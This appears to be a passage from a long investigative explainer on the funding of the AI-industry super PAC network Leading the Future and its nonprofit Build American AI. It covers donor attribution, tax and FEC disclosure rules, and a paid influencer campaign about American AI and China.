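The network may have double-counted transfers from Leading the Future to its affiliates when it added up the groups' receipts. This would account for about $23 million of the April gap. But it would make the small rise between the two totals harder to explain. Leading the Future moved another $13 million to affiliates in the first quarter, so with double counting the claimed total should have risen by at least $38 million.

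A rough reconstruction fits most of these figures. Suppose the network's $125 million total at the end of 2025 included two unpaid promises of $25 million each, one from Andreessen and Horowitz and one from the Brockmans. That leaves $24 million unexplained, close to the $20 million in cash outside the federal filings plus a few million in early ad spending. By April, Andreessen and Horowitz had paid, so only the Brockmans' $25 million was outstanding, and $39 million was unexplained.

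On these assumptions, donors had paid in about $115 million by April, and about two-thirds of it is traceable. No source confirms that Andreessen and Horowitz had pledged their second gift by the end of 2025, although two pledges of $50 million each would match the $100 million that the network announced at its launch. If the network counted no pledges in April, the untraceable amount is the full $64 million.

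The super PACs didn't need any of this hidden money for their election work. The network's $37.6 million in independent expenditures, the $3 million for Florida and the roughly $20 million left at the end total about $61 million, which is less than the $76 million from known donors. Organizations that don't file with the FEC most likely spent or still hold whatever else the network raised.

### "Backed by OpenAI and Palantir"

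Most of Leading the Future's disclosed money came from individuals, but people often attribute it to the companies those donors founded or work for. The summary of Moore's article on the launch, for instance, credited the $100 million to "heavy hitters like Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI". One reason is that FEC reports list each individual donor's employer. Citation Needed uses donors' company ties to rank "related companies" by the amount given, and it counts the Brockmans' $25 million as money from an AI company.

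Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, quotes the network's launch press release as describing "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, is the only AI company among the disclosed donors. It gave $100,000, less than a third of the cost of the ad that American Mission ran for Chris Gober in Texas.

Calling Andreessen Horowitz a donor is reasonable shorthand. The FEC data list its two founders as the donors, and Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) also credits them with the $25 million that arrived in February. But Leading the Future named the firm as one of its main donors, and Axios attributed the February money to the firm and its founders together. The firm has also argued for years against regulating AI state by state, so it would be surprising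 if the founders' gifts conflicted with its interests.

#### Palantir

The case for counting Palantir as a funder is much weaker. Palantir sells data and AI software to companies and government agencies, including US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Its link to the network is its co-founder Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist. Lonsdale promoted Leading the Future on CNBC in November 2025, and Lonsdale Enterprises gave American Mission $250,000, about 0.3 percent of the traceable money.

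CNN corrected its February 2026 report, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, to say that some current Palantir executives had made political donations but were not among Leading the Future's donors. Palantir did not respond to several requests for comment from CNN. Chief executive Alex Karp and co-founder Peter Thiel each gave hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2025 to committees aligned with Republican leaders in Congress. Citation Needed counts $5.5 million in Palantir-linked contributions to 98 recipients, including $1.5 million to Club for Growth Action, which supports small-government conservatives.

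Wright was interested in Palantir because of an ad that attacked Alex Bores for having worked there, claiming that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Bores, who says he quit over the company's ICE contract, accused the super PAC's backers of profiting from that work and then using the money to attack him. Palantir co-founder Lonsdale was publicly supporting the group behind the ad, so the accusation has some force as a charge of hypocrisy. It is less convincing as a claim about money, because Lonsdale's disclosed gift went to the network's Republican arm, and the Democratic arm, Think Big, paid for the campaign against Bores.

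"Backed by a co-founder of Palantir" is accurate. There's no public evidence that Palantir itself gave anything.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's president and his wife supplied a third of the traceable money, which makes it harder to separate OpenAI from the network. Their share was about half at the end of 2025, before Andreessen and Horowitz gave again.

OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), "We have not made donations to any super PACs." It said that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations". The FEC data are consistent with this, as none of the three super PACs lists OpenAI among its known donors. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the developers and individuals who "collectively" gave the $180 million, but it groups so many donors in one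 sentence that the claim isn't good evidence of a corporate gift.

The strongest evidence against OpenAI's account comes from Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director. On May 3, he told a Transformer reporter by text message that four separate entities were funding the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." Asked later how the leaders divided the work, Leamer wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. Both messages appear in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

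Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that OpenAI has funded the super PAC. Jesse Hunt, the super PAC's spokesperson, told Transformer that neither Leading the Future nor any affiliated super PAC or 501(c)(4) had ever received funding from OpenAI. Hunt added that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions on candidates, policy and operations. If those decisions include Build American AI's, this is the clearest statement so far that the two run both organizations.

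An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. This denial is broader than the June 1 post, which mentioned donations to super PACs, candidates and campaigns but not to nonprofits. For the Brockmans, the denial can only be true of direct donations, since Leading the Future passed some of its money to Build American AI in 2025.

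Leamer may have written "OpenAI" to mean Greg Brockman, as many reporters do. That seems the most likely explanation, because a false denial from either organization would be very damaging if the records ever came out. But Leamer ran the nonprofit, was well placed to know who funded it, and used the phrase "corporate funders", which is an odd way to describe a married couple giving their own money. The FEC reports support OpenAI's denial for the super PACs, but no public record can confirm or refute it for Build American AI.

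OpenAI also helped the network in ways that don't involve money. Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, was one of several people who advised on setting up Leading the Future, its super PACs and Build American AI. Transformer reported that people in AI policy believe Lehane chose Vlasto to co-lead Leading the Future, and neither that group nor OpenAI denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane was consulted during the super PAC's startup but has no current involvement. OpenAI's June 1 post, meant to answer employees' questions about the relationship, didn't mention his early role.

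Transformer also noticed that the network's positions had moved toward OpenAI's. In spring 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterward, once the bill had passed. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions of dollars against Bores, its co-sponsor. The American Innovators Network, another group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, had opposed both bills.

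The change is hard to explain by funding alone, since Andreessen and Horowitz have given twice as much as the Brockmans. OpenAI may have some influence over the network. Moffatt and Vlasto may also have wanted to look less hostile to regulation, and endorsing a bill that has already passed is an easy way to do that.

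## What must a 501(c)(4) tell the public about its money?

A 501(c)(4) must publish a tax return every year, but it can leave out its donors' names. The return shows how much the group raised and spent, the size of each large gift, who sits on the board and which contractors it paid the most. If the group runs ads for or against federal candidates, it must also report them to the FEC and sometimes name donors. Build American AI mainly runs issue ads, which rarely trigger FEC reports, so its tax returns are the main public record of its money. The return covering the influencer campaign that Wired reported in May 2026 may not appear until November 2027.

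### What the tax return shows

Most tax-exempt organizations that take in more than $50,000 a year must file Form 990 or a shorter version of it. Under the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, they must let anyone inspect and copy the return and its schedules for three years. The full form covers much more than the total an organization raised, although NOTUS wrote that a nonprofit running issue ads need only disclose that total.

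| Part of the return | What the public can see | What it could show about Build American AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue and expenses | Totals for the year | How much it raised in 2025 |
| Balance sheet | Assets and debts at the start and end of the year | Whether it held the roughly $20 million in cash that was missing from the network's federal filings |
| Officers and directors | Names and pay | Who sits on the board |
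| Contractors | The five highest-paid, if they earned more than $100,000 | Whether Targeted Victory is one of them |
| Schedule B | Amounts of large gifts | How many large donors it has |
| Schedule C | Election spending, including payments to political committees | Whether it has funded super PACs |
| Schedule I | Grants of more than $5,000 to other US organizations | Which allied groups it supports |
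| Schedule R | Related organizations and dealings with them | Whether it reports shared control with Leading the Future |

Schedule R, where a nonprofit lists related organizations, bears on who controls Build American AI. Two organizations are related, roughly, if one controls the other or the same people control both. If Build American AI listed Leading the Future, it would acknowledge shared control in a document its officers sign under penalty of perjury. Leaving the super PAC off would suggest that the two groups' leaders work together without formal power over both.

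If a nonprofit hires an agency and the agency pays others, only the agency appears on the contractor list. American Resolve's returns, for example, list Targeted Victory but not any broadcasters or websites that the firm paid. An influencer whom an agency pays on Build American AI's behalf would be just as hard to find.

### Why the donors' names are missing

On Schedule B, a group separately lists each person or organization that gave $5,000 or more during the year. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a 501(c)(4) writes "N/A" in place of the donor's name and address. It still enters the amount, which the public can see unless the figure would clearly identify the donor. The group must keep the names in its own records and give them to the IRS on request.

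As a result, a 501(c)(4) can receive a very large gift without the public learning who gave it. Building America's Future, a conservative 501(c)(4) that had previously channeled millions of dollars from Elon Musk, raised nearly $100 million in 2024. Shaw (2025) obtained its tax return in December 2025 and found that about $74.5 million of that came from one anonymous donation.

Build American AI's return for 2025 should have a line for the $500,000 from Leading the Future, which anyone could match to the super PAC's FEC report. The other lines would show how many other large donors it had that year. This would help check Nathan Leamer's statement that four separate entities fund the project, but only partly, since some of them may not have given until 2026.

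#### The 2020 Treasury rule

Until 2018, 501(c)(4)s had to list their donors' names on Schedule B, and the IRS removed the names before releasing the return. The IRS dropped the requirement in July 2018 without first asking for public comment. A year later, in *Bullock v. IRS*, a federal court in Montana threw out the change for that reason but did not rule on whether the policy was sound. The IRS then proposed the change again, received 8,387 comments and made it final in May 2020.

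The IRS said in *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020) that it didn't need donors' names every year because it could ask for them when it examined a particular group. Collecting the names also meant that staff had to redact them and might release them by mistake, as had happened with confidential information before. Opponents argued that the names could help the IRS decide which groups to examine, and that illegal foreign spending on elections would be harder to detect without them. The IRS replied that the change wouldn't affect how it chose cases and that Congress had not authorized it to enforce campaign finance law.

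The rule didn't change what the public could see, because donors' names were already confidential, but it eliminated a government copy that might have become public some other way. In December 2026, Political Wire's *Tax Filing Reveals Donors Behind Trump Library* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report about President Trump's library foundation, which had released a tax return without its donors' names. A document the foundation gave to the state of Florida helped show who had provided the $57 million it raised in 2025. The foundation is a charity, and charities must still put names on Schedule B. An unredacted return from a 501(c)(4) would have only "N/A" in place of the names, so reporters would learn them only if a state had required the group to supply them separately.

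An application for tax exemption can also reveal who funds a group, because the IRS must disclose any donors' names it contains. But a 501(c)(4) can skip the application and instead send the IRS a short notice, Form 8976, which the group doesn't have to make public.

### When Build American AI's returns are due

A nonprofit must file its annual return by the 15th day of the fifth month after its accounting year ends, according to the IRS's *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15* (2026). For a group that uses the calendar year, the 2025 return was due on May 15, 2026. Tax990's *Form 990 filing due date* explains that any group can get six more months by filing a form, without giving a reason. If Build American AI uses the calendar year and asked for an extension, its first return was due on November 16, 2026, because November 15 was a Sunday and the IRS accepts returns on the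 next business day.

No news report appears to have cited that return by early December. The group may still have met the deadline, since the IRS can take months to post a return online. Some returns become public quickly. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Presidential Library Raised $57.6M in Seven Months* (2026) described the library foundation's return for 2025 on November 17. A reporter can also ask Build American AI in writing for a copy, which the group would normally have 30 days to provide if it has filed the return.

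The first return can cover only the group's launch and the start of its $10 million ad campaign. The sign-up ads, influencer payments and data center campaign of 2026 belong in the next return, which is due on May 17, 2027. An extension would move the deadline to November 15, 2027, a year and a half after Wired's report on the influencers and a year after the midterms.

### When a nonprofit must report to the FEC

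Election law requires disclosure much sooner, but for far fewer messages. A nonprofit that spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures in a given election must report them to the FEC every quarter on Form 5. It must list whom it paid, how much, when and why, and which candidate it supported or opposed. It must also report larger sums within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election.

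A group may have to file these reports even if its ad avoids phrases such as "vote for." Under the test in the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, an ad also counts if its message is unmistakable and a reasonable person could interpret it only as a call to elect or defeat a particular candidate. The author's intent is irrelevant. The rule covers online ads as well as television.

A separate rule covers broadcast, cable and satellite ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election and can reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state, according to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*. A group that spends more than $10,000 a year on such ads must report the spending on Form 9. For the 2026 general election, the period covered by the rule began on September 4, four days after Build American AI announced its data center campaign. The date matters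 only if the group's television or radio ads named a federal candidate.

Online issue ads usually fall outside both rules, even when they name a politician, because the Form 9 rule doesn't apply to the internet. For example, Build American AI's ad asked viewers to "support President Trump's call for a national standard." It named Trump, but he wasn't a candidate in 2026, and the ad asked for support for a policy.

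In *Internet Communications* (2006), the FEC said that "the vast majority of Internet communications" would remain free from campaign finance regulation. It has since extended its rules to payments that boost a message's reach on a platform. For individuals and organizations, the change applies only to express advocacy, according to the law firm Wiley's *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries*. Whether a paid influencer must name the sponsor of a post is a separate question from whether the sponsor must report to the FEC.

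### When a nonprofit must name its donors

A nonprofit that files Form 5 must name some of its donors, and a court case expanded which donors it must name. In 2012 Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) affiliated with a Republican super PAC, reported more than $6 million in independent expenditures in Ohio's Senate race but named no donors. The FEC's regulation at the time required a group to name only people who had given to further "the reported independent expenditure". The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) explains that donors rarely earmark money for a particular ad, so nonprofits regularly reported their spending without naming anyone.

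Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, filed a complaint. The FEC's commissioners split 3–3 in 2015 and dropped the case, so CREW sued. A federal judge struck down the regulation in August 2018, and an appeals court agreed two years later. According to the FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020), the court found that the regulation conflicted with the law "twice over" because it omitted a general duty to name contributors and defined too narrowly the duty to name people who pay for independent expenditures.

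Under guidance that the FEC (2018) issued after the first ruling, a nonprofit that makes independent expenditures must name everyone who gave it more than $200 that year to influence federal elections. These donors include people whose money it used for gifts to candidates, parties or super PACs. The nonprofit must also identify which donors gave to support independent expenditures.

The ruling made anonymous election spending harder, but it left several ways around the duty:

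- **General gifts.** A donor who gives to support the nonprofit's work as a whole, without mentioning elections, probably doesn't have to appear. CREW (2022) argued that the ruling covers any gift earmarked for political purposes, but even on that reading someone has to show what the donor meant the money for.
- **Timing.** The law firm TRSG (2020) told clients that the duty seemed to cover only gifts received in the same quarter as the spending. If so, a donor could give in June for ads that run in October.
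- **Delay.** The fast reports on new ads don't have to include donors. Inside Political Law's *FEC Issues New Guidance on Donor Disclosure for Entities Making Independent Expenditures* (2018) pointed out that voters might not learn the names until months after the election.
- **Companies as donors.** The name on the report can be that of a limited liability company, which may tell readers little about whose money it was.

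The donor rule for television and radio ads reported on Form 9 is even narrower. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Federal Rules for Political Advertising on Television and Radio* (2014), corporations have to name only donors who gave at least $1,000 "for the purpose of furthering" such ads. Most advocacy nonprofits are corporations, so they can pay for the ads from general donations without naming any donors.

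### How political a 501(c)(4) may be

A group can't avoid naming its donors simply by doing a super PAC's work as a 501(c)(4), because election work can't be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity. Neither Congress nor the IRS has set a percentage limit, but many lawyers advise groups to keep election work below half of their spending. Under that advice, a group that spends $40 million in a year could spend a little under $20 million on elections.

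The tax limit and the FEC's reporting rules don't cover exactly the same activities. The IRS looks at an ad's timing, audience and content, so it may count an ad attacking a senator just before an election as political even if the ad never urges a vote. Gifts to super PACs also count as political. Influencer posts about competition with China don't, so each dollar a group spends on them lets it spend nearly another dollar on elections under the tax limit.

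A group that goes over the limit could lose its tax status. Under a similar FEC test, a group whose major purpose is federal elections must register as a political committee and disclose its donors. Both tests depend on all of a group's activities, so regulators probably couldn't judge a group until it had spent the money.

### Where a $10 million gift would appear

If an AI investor gives $10 million on February 10, 2026, what the public learns about the gift depends on which organization receives it and what that organization does next.

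| Route | First federal record of the money | What it shows | Does the public learn the investor's name? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To a super PAC | FEC report, by April 15, 2026 | The investor's name, employer, date and amount | Yes |
| To a nonprofit for issue ads | Tax return, as late as November 15, 2027 | A $10 million gift from "N/A" | No |
| To a nonprofit, which gives it to a super PAC in March | FEC report, by April 15, 2026 | A $10 million gift from the nonprofit | Usually not |

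The investor could delay disclosure of a gift to the super PAC by giving in a year without federal elections, when committees file less often. Andreessen's and Horowitz's first gifts to Leading the Future, for example, stayed out of FEC reports for five months. FEC reports also show where money came from more clearly than where it went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A super PAC that pays such a company discloses the payment, but the public may not learn who did the work.

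If the nonprofit buys issue ads, people may see them within days, and Google's and Meta's ad archives may show roughly what they cost. But a $10 million gift to the nonprofit could stay out of public records for 21 months. The nonprofit's tax return would then show that one donor gave that amount and list its largest contractors, but it wouldn't link the donor to any particular ad. The nonprofit might withhold even the amount if it would clearly identify the donor.

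If a nonprofit received a $10 million gift and paid $10 million to a super PAC, voters would see the nonprofit's name on the super PAC's report before the midterms. The nonprofit's tax return would later show both amounts, so a reader could guess that they were connected but not who gave the money. If election work has to stay below half of the nonprofit's spending, it would need to spend more than $10 million on other activities that year.

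The investor's name could still become public. The nonprofit would have to name the investor on Form 5 if it also made its own independent expenditures that quarter and the investor had given the money to influence federal elections. It could avoid this by leaving the ads to the super PAC. Federal law also bans making a contribution in someone else's name, which could apply if the investor had told the nonprofit to pass the money on. But enforcing the ban requires evidence of what the investor and the nonprofit agreed, and they would have little reason to put that in writing.

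Build American AI could give money this way to its own super PAC, Building the Future. FEC reports must name the nonprofit as the source, but the people who supplied the money could remain anonymous.

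## What was the influencer campaign, and did the posts have to name their sponsor?

In spring 2026, lifestyle influencers praised American AI in paid posts for Build American AI, and an agency offered other creators $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about China. The two best-documented posts carried an "ad" label but didn't name the sponsor. Federal law probably didn't require them to. The platforms have stricter rules but have enforced them unevenly.

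### What Wired found

Taylor Lorenz, a reporter who covers influencers and politics, learned of the campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to take part. Several other creators who had similar offers confirmed the details. The fullest second-hand account is The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The public record doesn't support the headline's claim that OpenAI and Palantir funded the network. The release also reprints long passages of Lorenz's article, which are more reliable than the commentary around them.

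The campaign had two phases. In the first, creators added brief praise of American AI to their usual posts. In early April, Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, explained on Instagram how AI helped her stay organized and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US." Around the same time, Uche Madson, a motherhood influencer in Virginia, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that "it's important we invest in American AI so America leads the way." The similar wording suggests that both creators worked from the same talking points.

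The second phase was about China. *The Influence Machine*, a commentary on Wired's findings, dates SM4's offers to April, and the marketing blogger Rafael (2026) wrote that this phase was underway at the start of May. An SM4 staffer told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important." Build American AI supplied a sample script that began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US." The speaker then worried that China could get her and her children's personal data and take American jobs, and ended by declaring herself "Team USA." According to IBTimes UK, the agencies suggested that creators talk about AI while cooking or looking after their children.

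The words "I just learned" are more misleading than anything in the first-phase posts that Lorenz quoted, because they present a line written by an advocacy group as something a parent has just found out. An "ad" label would tell viewers that someone had paid for the video, but they could still believe that the creator had found the information herself and was worried by it.

The campaign sought out creators with left-of-center audiences. In a briefing document for influencers, Build American AI said it wanted to expand from "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators to left-leaning political commentators, business and tech figures, and male lifestyle creators. The published excerpts don't explain this choice, but a likely reason is that conservatives could already hear the case for American AI from President Trump, while people on the left had few messengers they trusted. A national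 AI law would also need some Democratic votes in the Senate.

Linke and Madson both labeled their posts as advertisements but didn't disclose that the ads were for Build American AI, so the Tech Oversight Project's phrase "undisclosed influencer ads" is only partly right. The second phase is less clear. The accounts of Wired's report describe offers and a script, but they don't name any creator who posted the China message or say whether such posts were labeled.

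Some creators turned the offer down. They told Wired they were uncomfortable with the heavy focus on China and with turning lifestyle content into political messaging, according to IBTimes UK. Linke and Madson did not respond to Lorenz's requests for comment.

### How the network and OpenAI replied

A Republican operative answered Wired's questions on behalf of the campaign, according to both the Tech Oversight Project and *The Influence Machine*. Neither names the operative or quotes the answer, so they don't show how the network defended the campaign. The Tech Oversight Project presented the operative's party as a sign of bad faith because the campaign was courting left-leaning audiences. This is weak evidence, since the network has a leader from each party and has never hidden that, and a Republican can sincerely want Democrats to support American AI.

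An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them," according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. The denial of "any other support" is hard to reconcile with the advice that OpenAI's Chris Lehane gave when the network was starting up, unless OpenAI didn't count his advice as support from the company.

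Shortly before, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had reported that a contractor for Build American AI was using a site with AI "journalists" to target the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had apparently used the site "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the relationship. The network would find it harder to blame SM4 for the influencer campaign, because Build American AI itself wrote or supplied the sample script and the briefing document.

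### What nobody has established

The published accounts don't show how much the campaign cost, how many creators took part, how many people saw the videos or whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

The only known price is the $5,000 offer, and Linke and Madson may have received a different amount. The offer was at the low end of the going rate for political posts. Priorities USA, a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris in 2024, expected to pay $5,000 to $15,000 per post and reportedly spent $1 million on influencers, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025). At SM4's price, $1 million would buy 200 videos, not counting the agency's fee. Build American AI could easily have afforded that, but no source shows that it spent that much.

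The Google and Meta ad archives show what the group's sign-up ads cost, but they don't cover the influencer posts, because a platform doesn't sell an ad when an agency pays a creator to post on her own account. To add up the views, someone would first have to identify all the posts that Build American AI had paid for.

Follower counts are a poor substitute for data on views. Many of Madson's 412,000 followers may never have seen her video, and some people who don't follow her may have. No one seems to have surveyed viewers before and after they watched. Even with good data on views, a researcher would struggle to separate the effect of a few lifestyle videos from that of everything else Americans heard about AI and China in 2026.

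### Later reporting

Chinese state media picked up the story in June. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) used Lorenz's findings to argue that the US was hyping a "China AI Threat". It also said Leading the Future had raised "hundreds of millions", which is more than the network has claimed. The campaign was meant to warn Americans about China, but it also gave China's government a reason to dismiss such warnings. The warnings could still be true, since the sponsor's motives don't determine whether Chinese AI is a risk.

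According to Obsolete, Lorenz later worked with Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project on a report that connected Build American AI to two accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and used violent language. If the connection is right, this was a more serious deception than the influencer posts, because Linke and Madson are real people who told their followers they were advertising.

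In November, Model Republic, which the Midas Project publishes, described a much larger operation aimed at the right. It reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money through a marketing company called Urban Legend to promote a series of mostly pro-industry articles. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, found the influencers through the links they posted. Urban Legend pays creators for each click or other action, so it has to count those actions, and the links appear to pass through a tracking address with a code for the creator and the campaign. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, mostly unrelated to AI, and identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment.

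Most of the AI posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them. The one post that was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI suggests that the nonprofit may also have used Urban Legend, but one post isn't enough to tell how much it spent there. Other campaigns had ties to a different group, Innovation Council Action. Dowdell's method would also miss a video made for a flat fee, as SM4 offered, unless it included a tracked link.

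No regulator or platform appears to have announced any action over the SM4 campaign by early December 2026, possibly because the posts broke few rules that a government agency could enforce.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, and its Endorsement Guides explain how that law applies to paid recommendations. In a brochure for influencers, the FTC tells anyone who endorses a product on social media to make it obvious if they have a "material connection" to the brand, such as a payment, a free product or a family relationship. The disclosure lets people decide how much weight to give the recommendation.

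That reasoning also applies to a paid opinion about China, though the rule probably doesn't cover one. The New York Sun's *FEC Seeks Rules Reining in Social Media Influencers Peddling Candidates* states that the FTC's requirement "has never applied to political content."

One could reasonably argue that the Endorsement Guides cover the posts, because they define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry, such as American AI. Linke's video fits best because she described how AI helped her stay organized, much as she might have described a calendar app. The China script is the weakest match, since it doesn't recommend anything a viewer could buy or use. The FTC generally can't pursue genuine nonprofits, so it would probably have to act against SM4 or the creators. Even then, courts give speech about public issues more protection than ordinary advertising.

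Even if the Guides did apply, an "ad" label might satisfy them. A summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *New Guidelines Cement FTC’s Strong Influence Over Influencer Marketing*, lists "ad" and "sponsored" among the terms the FTC generally considers adequate. These terms work well in ordinary marketing because the brand is usually on the screen, so someone who sees "ad" next to a pair of running shoes can guess that the shoe company paid. If the post shows a mother praising American AI, the viewer might guess OpenAI, Google, the government or a phone company. The FTC asks influencers to reveal their relationship with "the brand", and a post that names no brand or sponsor doesn't really do that.

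### The Federal Election Commission

Election law does require some political ads to name who paid for them, in a "Paid for by" notice that the FEC calls a disclaimer. According to the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, political committees, including super PACs, must put one on every public communication, even if it doesn't urge a vote for or against anyone. Other groups need the notice on independent expenditures and on broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election.

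The rule doesn't apply to Build American AI's posts because the nonprofit isn't registered as a political committee and the posts didn't mention a candidate. It also doesn't apply because the FEC doesn't count a paid influencer's post as a "public communication."

The second exemption is for people paid "to create or share political content." In 2022 the FEC extended its definition to messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on someone else's website or platform. It said it meant to regulate only messages that someone pays to place through an outlet that another person normally owns or controls. The FEC excluded people paid to create or share content in a January 2024 explanation, quoted in Campaign Legal Center's petition, although an influencer's account might seem to be such an outlet. Its examples were a committee that pays someone to share its video with their followers and one that pays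 someone to create their own post.

Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) noted that influencers could still choose to disclose such payments. A campaign must put its name on an attack ad that it pays Instagram to show, but not on the same attack if it pays an influencer to post it. *Consumer Protection, Voter Deception*, a law journal article, calls the contrast with the FTC's approach a double standard, since an influencer has to tell followers about a free lipstick but not about a payment from a candidate.

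Campaign Legal Center traces the exemption to 2006, when the FEC decided not to make bloggers disclose payments from candidates and political committees. The FEC agreed with a commenter who argued that campaigns already reported these payments and that it would be unfair to require more of bloggers than of other people campaigns paid. The center responds that campaigns now usually pay agencies, so their reports don't show which influencers got the money. For example, the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to Village Marketing Agency, which doesn't appear to publish a list of the influencers it works with.

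The 2006 reasoning is even weaker for Build American AI, because its issue messages don't trigger FEC reports that could make up for the missing notice.

Campaign Legal Center petitioned the FEC in October 2025 to require disclaimers on paid influencer posts. Two of the agency's commissioners had complained in 2023 that it had "missed a golden opportunity" to deal with the issue. In the summer of 2026, the FEC lacked the quorum it needs to adopt new rules. Even if it granted the petition in full, posts like Linke's and Madson's would probably remain exempt, because the new rule would still apply only to messages that election law already covers. The rule would matter much more for influencers paid by candidates and super PACs.

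### TikTok and Instagram

TikTok has the strictest written rule. Before the 2022 midterms, it said it was banning paid political posts by influencers and would use staff and software to enforce its policies (Fortune, 2022). If that ban still applied in 2026 and covered messages like these, SM4 was offering creators $5,000 for posts that TikTok prohibited.

The China script seems political, though this is debatable. An advocacy group tied to a super PAC wrote it to shift public debate, while also campaigning for a national AI law. But the campaign's messages didn't mention a candidate, a party or a bill, and a creator could argue that "Team USA" is no more political than cheering at the Olympics. It is less clear whether Linke's video about staying organized was political.

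TikTok has also told creators to label all paid content, usually with a tag such as #ad. But labeling a political post as an ad means admitting to breaking the ban, so creators have a reason to leave the label off, and they will probably face no penalty if they do. In research on earlier political posts, the Mozilla Foundation found that political organizations had paid or promised to pay several US influencers on TikTok, and that TikTok didn't actively enforce its disclosure rule.

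The problem does not seem to have gone away. In NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), published days before the midterms, 35 percent of the TikTok influencers in a sting operation agreed to promote candidates without disclosing that they were paid. Promoting a candidate is plainly political, so creators willing to hide that sponsorship are unlikely to worry about hiding who paid for a video on American AI.

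Instagram's approach fits this campaign better. Its parent company, Meta, allows many paid posts but has long required creators to use a "paid partnership" label and tag the business partner, which shows viewers the partner's name as a handwritten "ad" does not. Linke and Madson posted on Instagram, and according to Wired neither disclosed who the ads were for. If Meta's usual policy applied to them, they probably broke it by not tagging Build American AI.

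A platform can remove a post or restrict an account for breaking its rules, but only if it notices the post, and it can't fine the sponsor as a regulator might. Axios wrote in 2023 that enforcement varied and that political ads could appear even on platforms that had banned them.

### One post under each rule

Suppose a creator marks a video "ad", says it's important for America to lead in AI, and names no sponsor or candidate. The table shows how each rule would apply.

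| Rule | Does it cover the post? | Does the post break it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC Endorsement Guides | Probably not, because the message is political | Unclear even if they apply, since "ad" reveals a payment but not who made it |
| FEC disclaimer rule | No | No |
| TikTok's ban on paid political posts | Only if TikTok considers the message political | Yes, if it does, even with the label |
| TikTok's labeling rule | Yes | No |
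| Instagram's paid partnership rule | Probably | Yes, unless the creator tags the sponsor |

Some of these answers would change if the post or its promotion were slightly different. If the creator told viewers to vote against a senator, Build American AI would probably have to report the payment to the FEC as an independent expenditure, but the video still wouldn't need a "Paid for by" notice. If the nonprofit paid Instagram to show the original video to more people, the video would probably appear in Meta's ad archive with the sponsor's name and a rough cost. If Leading the Future paid for that promotion instead, federal law would require a disclaimer, because super PACs must include one even on ads that don't mention a candidate.

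The same video can therefore name its sponsor or leave it out, depending on who pays and whether the money goes to the platform or the creator. Federal law requires the least disclosure when a nonprofit pays creators to post on their own accounts, which is the arrangement SM4 offered. Build American AI may have chosen influencers for a different reason, since lifestyle creators are also good at reaching people who ignore political ads.

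### Two kinds of missing information

Viewers of these videos didn't know that Build American AI had paid for them, and nobody outside the organization and its donors knows everyone who funded it. Reports on the campaign often call both problems "dark money", but different people could fix them, and fixing one wouldn't fix the other.

The first problem would have been easy to fix. Madson could have added "Paid for by Build American AI" to her caption, and SM4 or the nonprofit could have made this a condition of payment. The only drawback is that the video might have been less persuasive. A follower who searched for the name could then have found the group's ties to Leading the Future and read about the super PAC's donors.

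The follower still couldn't have learned whose money paid for the video. The FEC's disclaimer rule wouldn't help, because it requires naming the group that paid, not the people who funded it. The post that Dowdell found on X came close to this kind of disclosure, but its readers knew no more about the nonprofit's donors than Madson's followers did.

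## Who paid for Build American AI and its influencers?

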